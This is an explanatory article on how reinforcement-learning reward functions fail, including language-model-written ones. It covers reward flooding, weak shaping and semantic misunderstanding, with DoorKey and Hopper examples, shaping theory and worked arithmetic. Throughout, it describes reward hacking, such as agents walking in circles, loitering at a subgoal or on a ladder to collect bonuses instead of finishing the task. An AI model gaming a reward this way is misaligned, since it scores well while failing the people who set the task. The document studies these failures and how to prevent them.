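# Reward flooding and semantic misunderstanding: how reward functions fail in reinforcement learning

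## Rewards, shaping and three ways a reward function can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, and after each action a rule called the reward function gives it a number. The agent learns to make the sum of these numbers large, and in the standard set-up it has no other information about what the designer wanted. A flawed reward function can therefore produce an agent that scores well without doing the task, or one that learns nothing useful.

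Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined reward functions that large language models had written as code, and sorted the bad ones into three types. Some gave too much reward for something the agent could repeat (reward flooding). A few gave shaping rewards too small to guide learning (weak shaping). Others rewarded something other than the task (semantic misunderstanding). The names are recent, but the failures are older than language models and also occur in reward functions that people write or that computers learn from data.

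### How an agent learns from rewards

At each time step in reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, which may end when the agent reaches a goal, falls over or runs out of time. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for about 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and about 0.05 if it is 300 steps away.

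An agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training is a search for a good policy, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines as one that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

Policy-gradient methods carry out this search by adjusting the action probabilities directly. Wang and colleagues used one such method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), for all their training. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and records the rewards. A second learned function predicts the return from each state. An action's advantage is the return the agent obtained after taking it minus the predicted return. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, and it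 removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in one update. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the 20% limit and −0.39 without it. The negative average was due to a collapse on a single task.

PPO receives one number per step, so if a designer adds a bonus to the task's own reward, the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. PPO also updates the policy using the advantage, which measures return relative to a prediction. A reward that arrives whatever the agent does soon becomes part of that prediction and favours no action over another, and a very small difference in reward can be lost in the noise of the advantage estimate.

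### Two tasks: DoorKey and Hopper

DoorKey is a puzzle in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green goal square. It has seven actions, numbered 0 to 6, but only five do anything: turn left (0), turn right (1), move forward (2), pick up (3) and toggle (5), which opens the door. According to the *Door Key* documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains MiniGrid, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). The reward is almost 1 for a very quick success, 0.55 for a success halfway through the allowed steps and 0.1 for one on the last step. Everything else gives zero reward, including picking up the key and opening the door.

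This reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero except at rare events. An untrained agent has to complete the entire sequence in the right order by chance before it receives any reward above zero. Until then, every action has led to the same return, so PPO can't tell which actions are better.

Hopper has a dense reward, one that takes informative values at nearly every step. The agent controls a simulated one-legged robot, made up of a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, by applying torques at three joints. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page gives the reward at each step as the sum of three terms:

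- 1 point while the robot is "healthy", which mainly means that its torso is higher than 0.7 metres and leans by less than 0.2 radians;
- the robot's forward speed in metres per second;
- a small deduction for effort, which at the default settings cannot exceed 0.003.

An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, which is eight simulated seconds. A robot that stands still until the end collects about 1,000 points, and one that hops forward at a metre per second collects about 2,000. The point for staying healthy is constant, but the agent can still learn from it because a robot that falls stops earning it. Almost any change in behaviour changes the total slightly, so PPO has a signal to learn from starting with the first episode.

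In DoorKey, researchers can measure the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. Hopper has no goal to reach, so researchers usually report the return itself. This makes a faulty reward harder to notice, because the return used to evaluate the agent may be computed from that same reward.

### Shaping, and who writes it

Designers respond to sparse rewards by adding shaping, extra reward that helps the agent learn. A typical example is the first reward function that Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote for DoorKey in one of Wang and colleagues' runs. It added 0.2 when the agent first picked up the key and 0.25 when it first opened the door. These are milestone bonuses, and the code records which ones it has given so that it gives each only once per episode. The function also added a per-step bonus of 0.01 while the agent held the key.

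An untrained agent picks up a key by accident far more often than it completes the puzzle, so the bonus gives PPO something to reinforce early on. But shaping also changes what the agent is maximising to the shaped return, which is the sum of rewards including bonuses, and the policy with the highest shaped return may not finish the task. Potential-based shaping, in which the bonus is a discounted difference between scores assigned to successive states, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but ordinary bonuses like those above have no such guarantee.

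For a long time people wrote nearly all of this code by hand, as they did for Hopper and DoorKey, but language models now write a growing share of it. The best-known system is Eureka, from 2024. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's language model reads the environment's source code and a task description, writes a reward function, receives a summary of how training went, and revises the function by evolutionary search. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Text2Reward, a similar system that revises its code after human feedback, matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks. The instructions can be quite short. The system prompt in *MLREF* (2026) tells the model that it is a "reward engineer", asks for a function that will help the agent learn the described task, and specifies the technical format of the code.

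*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with language feedback, sets three conditions for such systems: the generated reward must compile, run, and reflect what the person meant. A computer can check the first two in seconds, but the third is much harder to check, and code that compiles and runs can still violate it.

Reward functions can also be learned from data. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models: people annotate the model's outputs, a second model learns from the annotations to predict human judgement, and its predictions serve as the reward in policy-gradient training. A mistake about what people value is then in the second model's weights, so it can't be found by reading the code.

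### The three failures in code

Reward flooding occurs when repeatable shaping reward adds up to more than finishing the task is worth, so that the agent collects it instead. Wang and colleagues describe per-step rewards that dominate the total and mask the signal from completing the task. Their example, for DoorKey, amounts to this line:

```
if action == 2: shaped_reward += 0.02   # every move forward
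```

Each forward move earns only 0.02, but fifty of them earn a full point, which is the most the goal can give, and the line does not limit how many moves are rewarded. It also checks only which action the agent chose, not whether the agent moved, so walking into a wall earns the same reward because it is also action 2.

In weak shaping the extra reward is too small, compared with noise and with the other reward terms, to change what the agent learns:

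```
if first_key_pickup: shaped_reward += 0.001
```

This line correctly rewards the agent for picking up the key, and does so only once. But a thousandth of a point hardly changes the advantage estimate, so the agent behaves much as it would without the bonus. Wang and colleagues rarely saw this failure and found it hard to distinguish from training that had gone wrong for other reasons. They warned the language model that even a bonus of 0.1 may be too small. A bonus of 0.02 can still be far too large if the agent can collect it often enough.

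Semantic misunderstanding occurs when the reward function misreads the task or its interface and pays for the wrong event, action or quantity. Wang and colleagues' full label is "semantic/API misunderstanding", an API being the set of names and numbers through which code addresses a program. They give two examples, wrong action numbers and data fields that the documentation does not mention. A line with the wrong number might be:

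```
if action == 1: shaped_reward += 0.02   # meant as "move right"
```

In DoorKey, action 1 turns the agent on the spot, so the line of code rewards spinning. Since the agent can spin indefinitely, the mistake also produces flooding. An invented field tends to have the opposite effect. If the code looks up a nonexistent "door_opened" field and treats the missing value as "no", the agent never receives the bonus, and the result looks like weak shaping. The behavior seen in training is therefore a poor guide to the underlying fault.

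Their label joins two mistakes that are better kept apart. An interface error is a mismatch between the code and its writer's intention: the writer wanted to pay for moving right and paid for turning. In a task misreading the code does what its writer intended, but the writer had the wrong idea of the task. A single line for Hopper can be an instance of either:

```
reward = obs[0]
```

In Hopper, the first number in the agent's observation, `obs[0]`, is the height of the torso, because the default settings leave out the robot's horizontal position. Two different mistakes could lead someone to write a reward for increasing `obs[0]`, and the agent's training would be identical either way. Believing that `obs[0]` is the horizontal position is an interface error. Someone who knows that it is height, but thinks hopping means getting as high as possible, has misunderstood the task, which is to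 move forward.

These failures need different remedies. When Wang and colleagues gave the language models a complete description of DoorKey's actions and data fields, an automatic check found no invalid action numbers or undocumented fields in the accepted functions. Better documentation may not help a writer who has misunderstood the purpose of the task. People also write reward code that doesn't match their intentions. Before version 5, Hopper's code gave the point for being healthy on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy, according to the Farama Foundation's version history. With the default settings, a fall ends the episode, so the error added about one point per episode.

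### Reward hacking and its causes

Reward hacking is the usual name for this kind of failure, in which an agent gets high reward without doing what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, makes this precise by comparing the true reward function with the proxy on which the agent trains. The pair is hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. The term describes an outcome, and the formal definition does not specify how the proxy came to be wrong.

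Their example of a cleaning robot shows how different faults meet the same definition. Suppose an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen are equally worth cleaning, but the proxy rewards only the attic. The robot then prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, because the proxy omits them. Now suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each. The proxy now includes every room but gives them the wrong values, so the robot prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom to cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined.

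Flooding and semantic misunderstanding can cause reward hacking, but weak shaping generally does not, because an agent that never finds the goal and barely responds to the bonus scores low by any measure.

An older scheme also sorts by cause. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divided the nine faulty rewards in their experiments into three types, which they illustrate with road traffic:

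| Type | What is wrong | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right aims with the wrong relative importance | Counting commute time properly but penalising acceleration, and so emissions, too little |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the same concept | Measuring congestion by average speed instead of commute time |
| Scope | The right quantity, measured over too small an area or time | Monitoring speed only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets |

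The two schemes overlap only partly. A task misreading, such as rewarding height instead of forward movement, is close to an ontological error. Flooding resembles misweighting because the amounts are wrong, but a misweighted reward contains only terms the designer wants, and nobody wants forward moves in DoorKey for their own sake. Weak shaping has no real counterpart in Pan and colleagues' scheme, because a bonus of 0.001 barely changes which policy is best and the agent fails to find that policy. Interface errors don't fit the scheme either, since all three of its types apply to code that measures what its writer intended.

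In the first version of their study, which drew on an audit of 49 generated reward functions, Wang and colleagues reported that flooding dominated in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as Hopper's torques, and semantic misunderstanding dominated in event-based tasks such as DoorKey. If this split is real, it tells a designer where to look first. A designer rewarding a robot at every step would start by adding up the bonuses over an episode, while one working on a task with keys and doors would start by checking what each event and action number means. However, the flooding examples that Wang and colleagues print, 0.02 for each forward move and 0.01 for each step with the key, both come from DoorKey. It is therefore unclear whether the split holds for dense continuous-control rewards and sparse event tasks in general, or depends on which tasks and prompts the audit happened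 to include.

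## Theory: when a repeated bonus outweighs the goal, and when a bonus is too small to matter

A designer can often work out before training whether a per-step bonus will flood a task. Suppose an agent is standing next to the goal. It can step onto the goal, receive a reward R and end the episode, or it can wait and collect a bonus b. An agent that waits for one step and then finishes gets b now and R a step later, which is worth γR. Waiting pays when b + γR is more than R, which rearranges to

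b > (1 − γ)R.

An agent that never finishes collects b + γb + γ²b + …, which approaches b ÷ (1 − γ) in a very long episode. Comparing this sum with R gives the same condition. With γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 1, the break-even bonus is 0.01 per step.

Discounting limits the total value of an endless stream of bonuses, which can keep it below the value of reaching the goal. Without discounting, an agent with n steps left collects nb by never finishing, which is more than it would get by finishing immediately if nb exceeds R. The agent can get even more by collecting bonuses until the last moment and then finishing. If the goal reward stays the same throughout, any positive bonus therefore makes delay worthwhile.

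### The threshold in DoorKey

The formula requires a step limit, but the Farama Foundation page does not give a number for DoorKey-8×8, the version on an eight-by-eight grid. According to *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022), the limit is 640 steps, and an agent that takes the direct route finishes in 18 steps and earns 0.9747. *StructRL* (2026) lists 360 steps for the six-by-six version. Both limits are ten times the square of the grid's width.

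An agent that could finish on step 18 therefore has about 620 steps left in which to collect bonuses instead. The break-even bonus depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor γ | Bonus per step above which never finishing beats finishing | Value of 0.01 per step, collected to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 | 1.00 |
| 0.999 | 0.0021 | 4.6 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.0016 | 6.2 |

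Without discounting, the threshold is about a sixth of its value at γ = 0.99. DoorKey's goal reward also shrinks by 0.0014 with each step, so a short delay loses slightly more reward. At γ = 0.99, delaying the goal by one step increases the return only if the bonus is above about 0.011, whereas abandoning the goal altogether increases it once the bonus reaches 0.0098.

If every step is a forward move, the bonus of 0.02 per move is well above both figures and is worth about 2 points to an agent that never finishes, twice as much as the goal. But turning also takes a step and earns nothing. An agent walking around a two-by-two square turns as often as it moves, so it averages 0.01 per step, right at the threshold. Around a three-by-three square, it makes eight moves for every four turns and averages 0.013. An agent pushing against a wall would get the full 0.02. Wang and colleagues report that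 their agent learned to walk in circles and finished only about 5% of the time.

Their other example, a bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key, nearly outweighs finishing the task. The code stops giving this bonus once the door is open, and it gives 0.25 for opening the door. For an agent at the door with the key, eight steps from the goal, holding the key until time runs out is worth about 1.00. Opening the door and finishing is worth 0.25 plus a discounted 0.90, or 1.15, so the best policy under this reward function still finishes the task.

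Without discounting, holding the key earns more than reaching the goal. Holding it for 620 steps adds up to 6.2 points, or about 3.6 after a penalty that the function applies in the last fifth of the episode, while opening the door and finishing earns only about 1.2. Training logs show the shaped return without discounting, so a reward function can look flooded to a researcher reading the log even though the discounted sum that PPO maximises is higher for reaching the goal.

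A bonus below the threshold can still trap an agent, because the formula assumes that the agent can already finish reliably, which it can't early in training. Suppose its current policy reaches the goal in one attempt out of ten, taking 100 steps. The goal reward is then 0.86, discounting reduces it to 0.31, and the one-in-ten chance reduces it to 0.03. The break-even bonus for this agent is about 0.0003 per step, and 0.01 is about 30 times higher. PPO compares actions by their returns under the current policy, so it can reinforce holding the key long before the agent has succeeded often enough to learn that finishing brings a higher return.

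### Potential-based shaping

A designer can reward progress without giving the agent a reason to loiter, by paying for changes in a score. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard result. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following shaping reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

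This shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any choice of Φ, including a bad one.

The proof rests on cancellation. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. The sum telescopes to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect Φ(s₀) because it is the potential of the starting state.

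But the agent can affect Φ(s_N) by choosing where to be when the episode ends. The 1999 theorem covers tasks that go on for ever or end in a single fixed state, and many practical tasks do neither. The usual correction is to set the potential to zero when the episode ends, whatever the final state. The total is then −Φ(s₀) for every possible course of events, so shaping cannot favour one over another. Grześ proposed this correction in 2017, and Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe it in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024).

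*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the effect on loops with an agent that moves along a row of four positions towards a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses 1 point per move. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right. Moving right then earns a net 2 points and moving back loses 1, so the agent gains a point from each round trip. With no discounting, it can repeat this forever and earn more than the goal is worth. Giving the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 fixes the problem. Moving right still earns 3 extra points, but moving left now loses 3 extra, so the agent loses 2 points on each round trip, as it did without the bonus.

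With discounting, the shaping rewards along a loop of k steps that returns to s add up to (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s), which is usually not zero. But the loop also delays all later shaping rewards by k steps, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Klassen's slides give the proof in terms of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then behaving optimally. Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action available in s, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The same subtraction applies to the returns of any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

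A per-step bonus fails this test because an agent gains reward by leaving a state and returning to it. This failure is closely connected to the break-even formula. Suppose every state has the same potential, −b ÷ (1 − γ). The shaping reward on an ordinary step is then b, the same as a per-step bonus. But the potential has to rise to zero when the episode ends, so the shaping reward on the last step is b ÷ (1 − γ), which is 1 when b = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. A plain per-step bonus omits this final reward, which would make up for the future bonuses the agent gives up by finishing.

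*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that any shaping reward without the potential form may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Designers often do, which explains why many milestone bonuses do no harm.

### Milestone bonuses as potentials

A milestone bonus looks like a potential if the state includes a record of what has happened. Klassen's slides describe an experiment in which Ng and colleagues used such a record. An agent in a grid world had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The state included the number of flags the agent had collected, and one of the potentials rose by an equal amount with each flag. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treats potentials of this kind as fixed functions of an enlarged state, so the theorem still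 covers them.

The milestones in the DoorKey function described earlier, 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, suggest a potential of 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent has the key and 0.45 once the door is open. With γ = 0.99, true potential-based shaping would then pay:

| Event | Potential-based reward | Milestone bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 0.198 | 0.2 |
| Each further step before opening the door | −0.002 | 0 |
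| Opening the door | 0.2455 | 0.25 |
| Each further step before the end | −0.0045 | 0 |
| End of the episode, door open | −0.45 | 0 |

Potential-based shaping and milestone bonuses give nearly the same rewards for the two events. The main difference is that potential-based shaping subtracts those rewards again, partly through a small penalty at every step and mostly at the end, while milestone bonuses stay in the agent's total reward.

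In DoorKey this hardly matters, because every successful episode earns both bonuses. An agent that has collected them and still has time can only gain by going on to the goal. The bonuses therefore cannot make failure more rewarding than success, although with discounting they may favour a route that reaches the key sooner.

When a subgoal is optional, a milestone bonus can change the best policy. For example, if the door is already unlocked and the key is off the direct path, a bonus of 0.2 at γ = 0.99 justifies a detour of about 20 steps to fetch a key the agent does not need. The damage is limited because the agent can collect the bonus only once, but no theorem rules out the damage entirely.

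In the first version of their study, Wang and colleagues interpreted milestone bonuses as approximate potentials, though they added that this was not a guarantee. They withdrew the interpretation in the revised version, noting that the generated functions lack the discount correction and sometimes include other terms, such as penalties for standing still. They also warned that even one-time bonuses can change which course of action the agent prefers. In the related-work section, however, they still call the bonuses "rough approximations to potential-based shaping". That description is reasonable for DoorKey's two milestones but would be wrong for the per-step bonus in the same function.

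### When a bonus is too small

A shaping bonus can leave the best policy unchanged and still not help the agent find it. Bahrpeyma notes that theorists understand well when shaping preserves the solution, but know much less about when it makes the solution easier to find. Weak shaping falls under the second question. No formula gives the smallest bonus that helps, because the same bonus can be ample in one setting and useless in another.

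One reason a small bonus may not matter is that returns are noisy. Suppose an agent reaches the goal by luck in 2% of episodes and earns about 0.7 when it does. The standard deviation of its return per episode is then about 0.1. If picking up the key adds 0.001, it takes roughly 10,000 episodes for the random error in the average return to shrink to the size of that bonus. Wang and colleagues trained for 3,000 episodes. A bonus of 0.1 is already about as large as the noise in a single episode.

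Other rewards can obscure a bonus in the same way. In Hopper, the robot earns one point for each step it stays healthy, and the total varies by hundreds of points depending on when it falls, so a bonus of a thousandth of a point is hard to detect.

An incentive to explore can also weaken the effect of a bonus. PPO is often used with an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours policies with more random choices. Wang and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.1 in the grid worlds and 0 in continuous control. In the simplest case, a single choice between two actions whose values differ by d, the best policy with entropy weight c picks the better action e^(d/c) times as often as the other. At a weight of 0.1, the ratio is 1.01 if the difference is 0.001, 1.2 if it is 0.02, 2.7 if it is 0.1 and 7.4 if it is 0.2. In this case, an advantage of 0.001 leaves the agent choosing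 almost at random, and the warning that even a bonus of 0.1 may be too small seems sensible.

Many PPO implementations, however, rescale the advantages in each batch by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If the key bonus is the only reward in the batch, its size then cancels out, and a bonus of 0.001 can change the policy nearly as much as a bonus of 1. This is likely early in DoorKey training, since Wang and colleagues updated the policy after every 512 steps and most early batches would contain no success.

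Rescaling helps less when anything else in the batch varies. An occasional goal reward raises the standard deviation, which again makes the bonus too small to matter. Errors in the predicted returns have the same effect. If an untrained prediction network makes errors of a few hundredths from state to state, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them along with the bonus.

Rescaling might explain why Wang and colleagues found weak shaping in only one of their 49 functions, but they do not list it among their training settings. A simpler explanation is that the prompt for the first version specified bonuses between 0.1 and 0.3, so a language model following it would be unlikely to write a bonus of 0.001. Their audit is therefore weak evidence of how often weak shaping occurs when designers choose the amounts themselves.

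### Initial values and action gaps

Even potential-based shaping can be too weak, or can slow an agent down. Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011, first published in 2003). Q-learning estimates the Q-value of each action in each state and corrects these estimates with experience. Wiewiora compared a Q-learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. Given the same experiences, both learners make identical corrections at every step. Their estimates for state s always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so the learners behave identically under the usual methods of choosing actions.

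On this account, potential-based shaping changes the agent's starting estimates but gives it no continuing incentive. A potential close to zero everywhere barely changes those estimates, so the agent learns about as fast as it would without shaping. A badly wrong potential gives the agent misleading estimates that it has to unlearn. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a single goal, a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need a time that grows exponentially with the size of the task to first find the goal. If the environment is deterministic and the initial estimates are too high, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent tries another action whenever one turns out worse than estimated.

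*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, since both learners must receive the same sequence of samples. Wiewiora's proof is also limited to Q-learning and related algorithms, so it doesn't cover PPO. Where the proof does apply, the starting estimates clearly matter. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid with the best available potential, the true value of each state. With this potential, correct actions have a shaped value of zero and all others have negative values. Learning is fastest when the initial estimates are just below zero, because a correct action then stands out the first time the agent tries it.

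*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) also studies how much an action stands out. It measures the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. In one experiment, the agent had to walk along a chain of 60 states with a discount factor of 0.95. A reward of 1 at the goal gave an action gap of about 0.0024. This is the value lost by wasting one step at the far end of the chain, which is (1 − γ)R, as in the break-even formula, multiplied by 0.95⁵⁹ for the distance. A penalty of 1 for every step leads to the same best policy but gave a gap of 0.0485, twenty times larger, and Q-learning learned much faster with it.

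Sowerby and colleagues then added a subgoal at every third state. When every subgoal had the same reward, −0.7 compared with −1 for an ordinary step, the agent learned more slowly than it did with no subgoal rewards. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal. They also gave every state its own reward. One version of this dense reward, computed to keep the action gap large, worked well, and another with a gap near zero did much worse. In the successful version, all the intermediate rewards were negative to stop the agent from preferring them to the goal.

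These experiments used Q-learning in very small worlds, so the numbers will not carry over to PPO on a robot. The experiments do suggest that making the bonus larger, the usual remedy for weak shaping, is an incomplete fix, because the pattern of rewards across states can matter as much as their size. They also show that a dense reward can be weak.

A larger bonus also carries more risk of flooding, unless it is potential-based. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid robot. The potential-based terms barely sped up learning, but they tolerated changes of scale much better than the ordinary ones and so were easier to tune.

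### Treating means as ends

In some environments, a very small reward for a subgoal is enough to ruin the outcome. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, in which the agent acts forever and aims for the highest average reward per step.

- In the common state, the reward is 0. The agent can try to leave, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε.
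- In the subgoal state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- In the goal state, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the subgoal and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward function wrongly gives 5 at the subgoal, a twentieth of the goal reward. Under this faulty reward, staying there yields 5 per step, while the full circuit yields only 1.03. The agent therefore stays and earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

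A much smaller error would also make staying the better choice. With these numbers, the faulty reward at the subgoal only has to exceed 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the goal reward. As in the break-even formula, staying is better when the reward the agent can collect at every step exceeds the goal's value per step. That value was small in DoorKey because of discounting, and it is small here because of the long wait between visits.

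Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment this sensitive. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, other states are valuable as steps towards that reward and the agent can occupy them as often as it likes, but they give much less reward than the average. The paper's theorem covers faulty rewards that mix each state's true reward with its value, meaning the future reward it leads to. The agent gets stuck at the subgoal if M is large enough and ε small enough, even when value is a small share of the mixture, provided that share does not shrink to zero.

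The value of a state is also a potential that Ng and colleagues recommended. Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for changes in value, so staying in a promising state brings no lasting gain. The faulty rewards in the theorem give the agent credit for value itself at every step, so a signal that correctly guides it to promising states also gives it a reason to stay in them.

Marklund and colleagues also analysed how the mistake can arise without hand-added bonuses, when rewards are learned from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. A person may prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position, but the standard learning method assumes that the preference reflects only the rewards within the clip. If each clip shows a single step, the two clips in a pair start from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns the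 value of each state instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. Marklund and colleagues connect this to an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent learned from such a reward and stayed at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use on its way to a key.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of a mixed reward to be too strict for real systems. But DoorKey roughly has both properties. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can collect that reward only once, while it can hold the key until the episode ends. Hopper has no such goal. If a designer adds a small per-step bonus to each task, the theory predicts that flooding is a greater danger in DoorKey, the event-based task, than in Hopper, the opposite of what the domain split suggests.

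## Theory: what misreading a task does to its reward, and why dense and event rewards should fail differently

The break-even condition and the arithmetic of weak shaping both assume that each bonus rewards the event its writer had in mind. To see what happens when it doesn't, it helps to write the reward function as a weighted sum:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k.

Each f is either a quantity the code measures, such as forward speed, or a condition that equals 1 when true and 0 when false. Each w is a weight. Over an episode, a term contributes its weight times N, the sum of its f over all steps. For a condition, N is the number of steps on which it is true.

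The first reward function that Claude Haiku wrote for DoorKey then gives this shaped return, ignoring discounting:

goal reward + 0.2K + 0.25D + 0.01H − 0.02L.

K is 1 if the agent picks up the key, and D is 1 if it opens the door. H counts the steps on which it holds the key while the door is closed, and L counts the steps it spends in the last fifth of the episode. K and D cannot exceed 1, but H can exceed 600, so the term with the smallest weight can be the largest.

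Flooding and weak shaping are both errors in the product wN. In flooding, a repeatable term's weight is too large for the number of times the agent can collect it. In weak shaping, the product is too small to affect learning. Both can happen when f detects exactly what the writer intended, whereas in semantic misunderstanding f itself is wrong.

Pan and colleagues drew a similar distinction between misweighting, which changes a coefficient, and ontological errors, which replace a quantity. In one of their cases, a simulated epidemic, the proxy reward omits the political cost of restrictions. They class this as an ontological error, but it could equally be classed as misweighting, with that term's weight set to zero. The analysis below counts only the terms in the code, so it treats a missing term as an error of meaning that no change to the existing weights can fix.

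### The rescaling test

This suggests a test for a faulty reward function. We keep every f fixed, but can change the sizes of the weights and limit any bonus to being given once. If some combination of these changes repairs the reward, the fault was one of magnitude; otherwise it was one of meaning.

The test needs two restrictions. First, the weights must keep their signs, because rewarding distance from the goal instead of closeness is an error of meaning, even though a minus sign would fix it. Second, a repaired term must help the agent learn the task. Otherwise every harmful bonus would pass, because shrinking it almost to zero makes it harmless.

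The bonus of 0.001 for picking up the key is a fault of magnitude, because multiplying it by 200 gives a useful milestone bonus. An excessive bonus for holding the key is also a fault of magnitude, because reducing it to 0.001 per step would put it well below the break-even point at γ = 0.99 while still making picking up the key worth up to 0.1. A bonus that depends on a nonexistent "door_opened" field is not a fault of magnitude, because its f is always zero and multiplying it by any number still gives zero.

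The result is less clear for Wang and colleagues' main example of flooding, the bonus of 0.02 per forward move. A smaller bonus would stop the agent from walking in circles but would do little to help it find the key. The agent receives the same bonus whether it steps towards the key, steps away from it or pushes against a wall. At best, a small bonus would discourage the agent from turning on the spot. The example is partly an error of meaning, because the code rewards the forward action when its writer presumably wanted progress.

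Other mistakes combine the two faults more openly. In DoorKey, the agent observes a seven-by-seven area, with three numbers for each cell: the type of object, its colour and its state. For a door, state 0 means open, 1 closed and 2 locked. Suppose a writer wants to reward the agent for opening the door and writes:

```
if (obs[:, :, 2] == 0).any(): shaped_reward += 0.25   # meant as "door is open"
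```

MiniGrid also stores a 0 in this position for cells that contain no door, so the condition is true at every step and the agent receives 0.25 each time, about 25 times the break-even bonus. The line needs two changes. Giving the bonus only once stops the flooding, but the agent then gets 0.25 on its first step whatever it does, and learns nothing from it. Correcting only the condition, so that it checks for an open door, still lets the agent collect 0.25 per step by standing and looking at the door.

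The rescaling test is easier to apply by reasoning than by experiment. A few failed training runs with different weights do not show that every choice of weights would fail, and the outcome may depend on the learning algorithm. A quicker check is to compare how often each reward term triggers with how often the intended event happens. If the door bonus is given 640 times in an episode in which the door opened once, the condition is wrong or the code lacks a once-only rule. This check catches interface errors but misses task misreadings, because someone who misread the task will also count the wrong event.

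### Why symptoms do not identify causes

Researchers often see only the training results, which are a poor guide to what is wrong with the reward function. Wang and colleagues used two automatic rules in their sparse tasks. One flagged possible accumulation of shaping reward when the mean shaped return was above 0.5 and the success rate below 20%. The other flagged possible weak shaping when the mean return was below 0.1 and the success rate below 10%. Neither rule can identify semantic misunderstanding, which has no characteristic symptom.

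The following DoorKey examples all produce a low success rate. Each assumes that the bonus shown is the only shaping reward.

| Cause | DoorKey example | Shaped return | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable bonus too large | 0.02 for every step holding the key | High | Flooding |
| Bonus too small | 0.001 for first picking up the key | Low | Weak shaping |
| Misread condition that never fires | 0.25 if a nonexistent "door_opened" field is true | Low | Weak shaping |
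| Misread condition that fires constantly | 0.25 whenever a 0 appears among the state numbers | High | Flooding |
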